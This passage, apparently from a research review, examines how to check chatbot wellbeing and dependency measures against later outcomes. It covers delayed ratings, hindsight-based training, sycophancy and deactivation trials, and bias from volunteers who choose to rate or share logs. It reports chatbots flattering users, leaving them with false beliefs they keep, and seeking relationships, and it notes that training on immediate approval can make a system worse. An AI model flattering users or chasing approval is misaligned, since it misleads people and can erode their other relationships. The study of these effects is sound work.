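Asking users to rate a conversation again later can show whether their approval lasts. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) collected 182 chatbot conversations from eight people, who rated 71 of them twice, about 44 hours apart on average. Only the trust ratings changed significantly (p = 0.045), mostly downward. That could be chance, given that there were only eight people and several qualities were tested. The interviews are more informative, because participants said they had changed their minds after seeing how the advice worked out, or when something later reminded them of the conversation.

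*RLHS* (2025) tested more directly how knowing the outcome affects ratings. People rated a chatbot's help, then learned about its consequences and rated it again. For a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction fell once people knew the consequences, and the immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with how much the help had benefited them. For a chatbot trained on ratings given with hindsight, satisfaction did not fall and the correlation was significant. Immediate approval can therefore be a fair criterion for some systems but not others, and training a system on it may make it a worse one.

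Users' later judgments can also be wrong. A woman whose sister stops speaking to her may blame the chatbot for a quarrel that would have happened anyway. Nor does waiting help when users remain mistaken. Most of the users in Sharma and colleagues' data who had adopted false beliefs continued to hold them, so they would give the same thumbs up if asked again.

Outcomes that don't depend on the user's opinion of the chatbot avoid that problem. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 people to talk through personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot for three weeks, or to use none. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful than people with the neutral one did. They also became less satisfied with their contact with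 other people, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale.

This supports the view that users overlook a drawback, though a small one. In a random pairing of one person from each group, the person with the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied about 56% of the time. Time spent with others did not change. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of people who tried all three styles preferred the sycophantic one, typically saying that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to cite objective advice. Some users therefore seem to know what they are choosing and to want company more than advice.

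*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) also found that immediate and longer-term effects differed. People's mood was 2.5 percentage points better with a chatbot designed to seek a relationship than with one designed to avoid it. The benefit shrank with repeated sessions, and psychosocial health did not improve.

None of these experiments checks a classifier's score against what later happened to the same person. A trial in which people stop using AI could do this. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned people to give up AI assistants and followed them with daily surveys, an endline survey and another survey two weeks later. It has the comparison without AI that the ChatGPT trial lacked. If researchers scored participants' conversations before such a trial, a valid dependency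 score should predict who finds it hardest to stop and who quickly starts again. High scores for users who talk to a chatbot constantly but give it up without trouble would be evidence against the score's validity.

### Whose judgments are missing

All of this evidence comes from people who agreed to give it. In Potteiger's data, customers rated about one conversation in eighteen. In the published counts, GPT-5.4 judged the customer unsatisfied in 16% of all conversations but in under 6% of the rated ones, so unhappy customers were apparently more likely to leave without rating. Weighting the results to match the full set would raise the share of low ratings from 9% to about 13.5%, and even that estimate assumes that customers who gave no rating would have rated as similar customers did.

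A classifier validated on ratings from volunteers can look more or less accurate than it is. If people who feel pressured tend to close the app, the remaining ratings of pushy replies will come from people who didn't mind them, and the classifier will appear to raise false alarms. If mostly angry users respond, it will appear to raise fewer false alarms than it does. Thumbs ratings on Claude.ai could be biased in either direction.

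Conversation logs are harder to obtain than ratings. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 active Character.AI users, 237 of whom shared their chat histories. People may well withhold their most embarrassing conversations, which are likely to include the ones that matter for dependency. Long studies also lose participants. Of the 2,539 people recruited for the ChatGPT trial, 981 completed it.

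Longer follow-up causes problems even with participants who stay in the study. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice. Users named a single main purpose in the first survey and rated each purpose separately in the second, because many had more than one. The second format is better, but the new wording could account for part of any change in reported companionship.

Researchers can check for some of these gaps. The 237 people who shared their histories had answered the same survey as the other 894, so the team can compare the two groups on loneliness and reported use. A developer can also pay a random sample of users to give a rating, instead of waiting for volunteers. Both steps miss people who had already deleted the app, and a survey of active users can't show whether pressure drove those people away.
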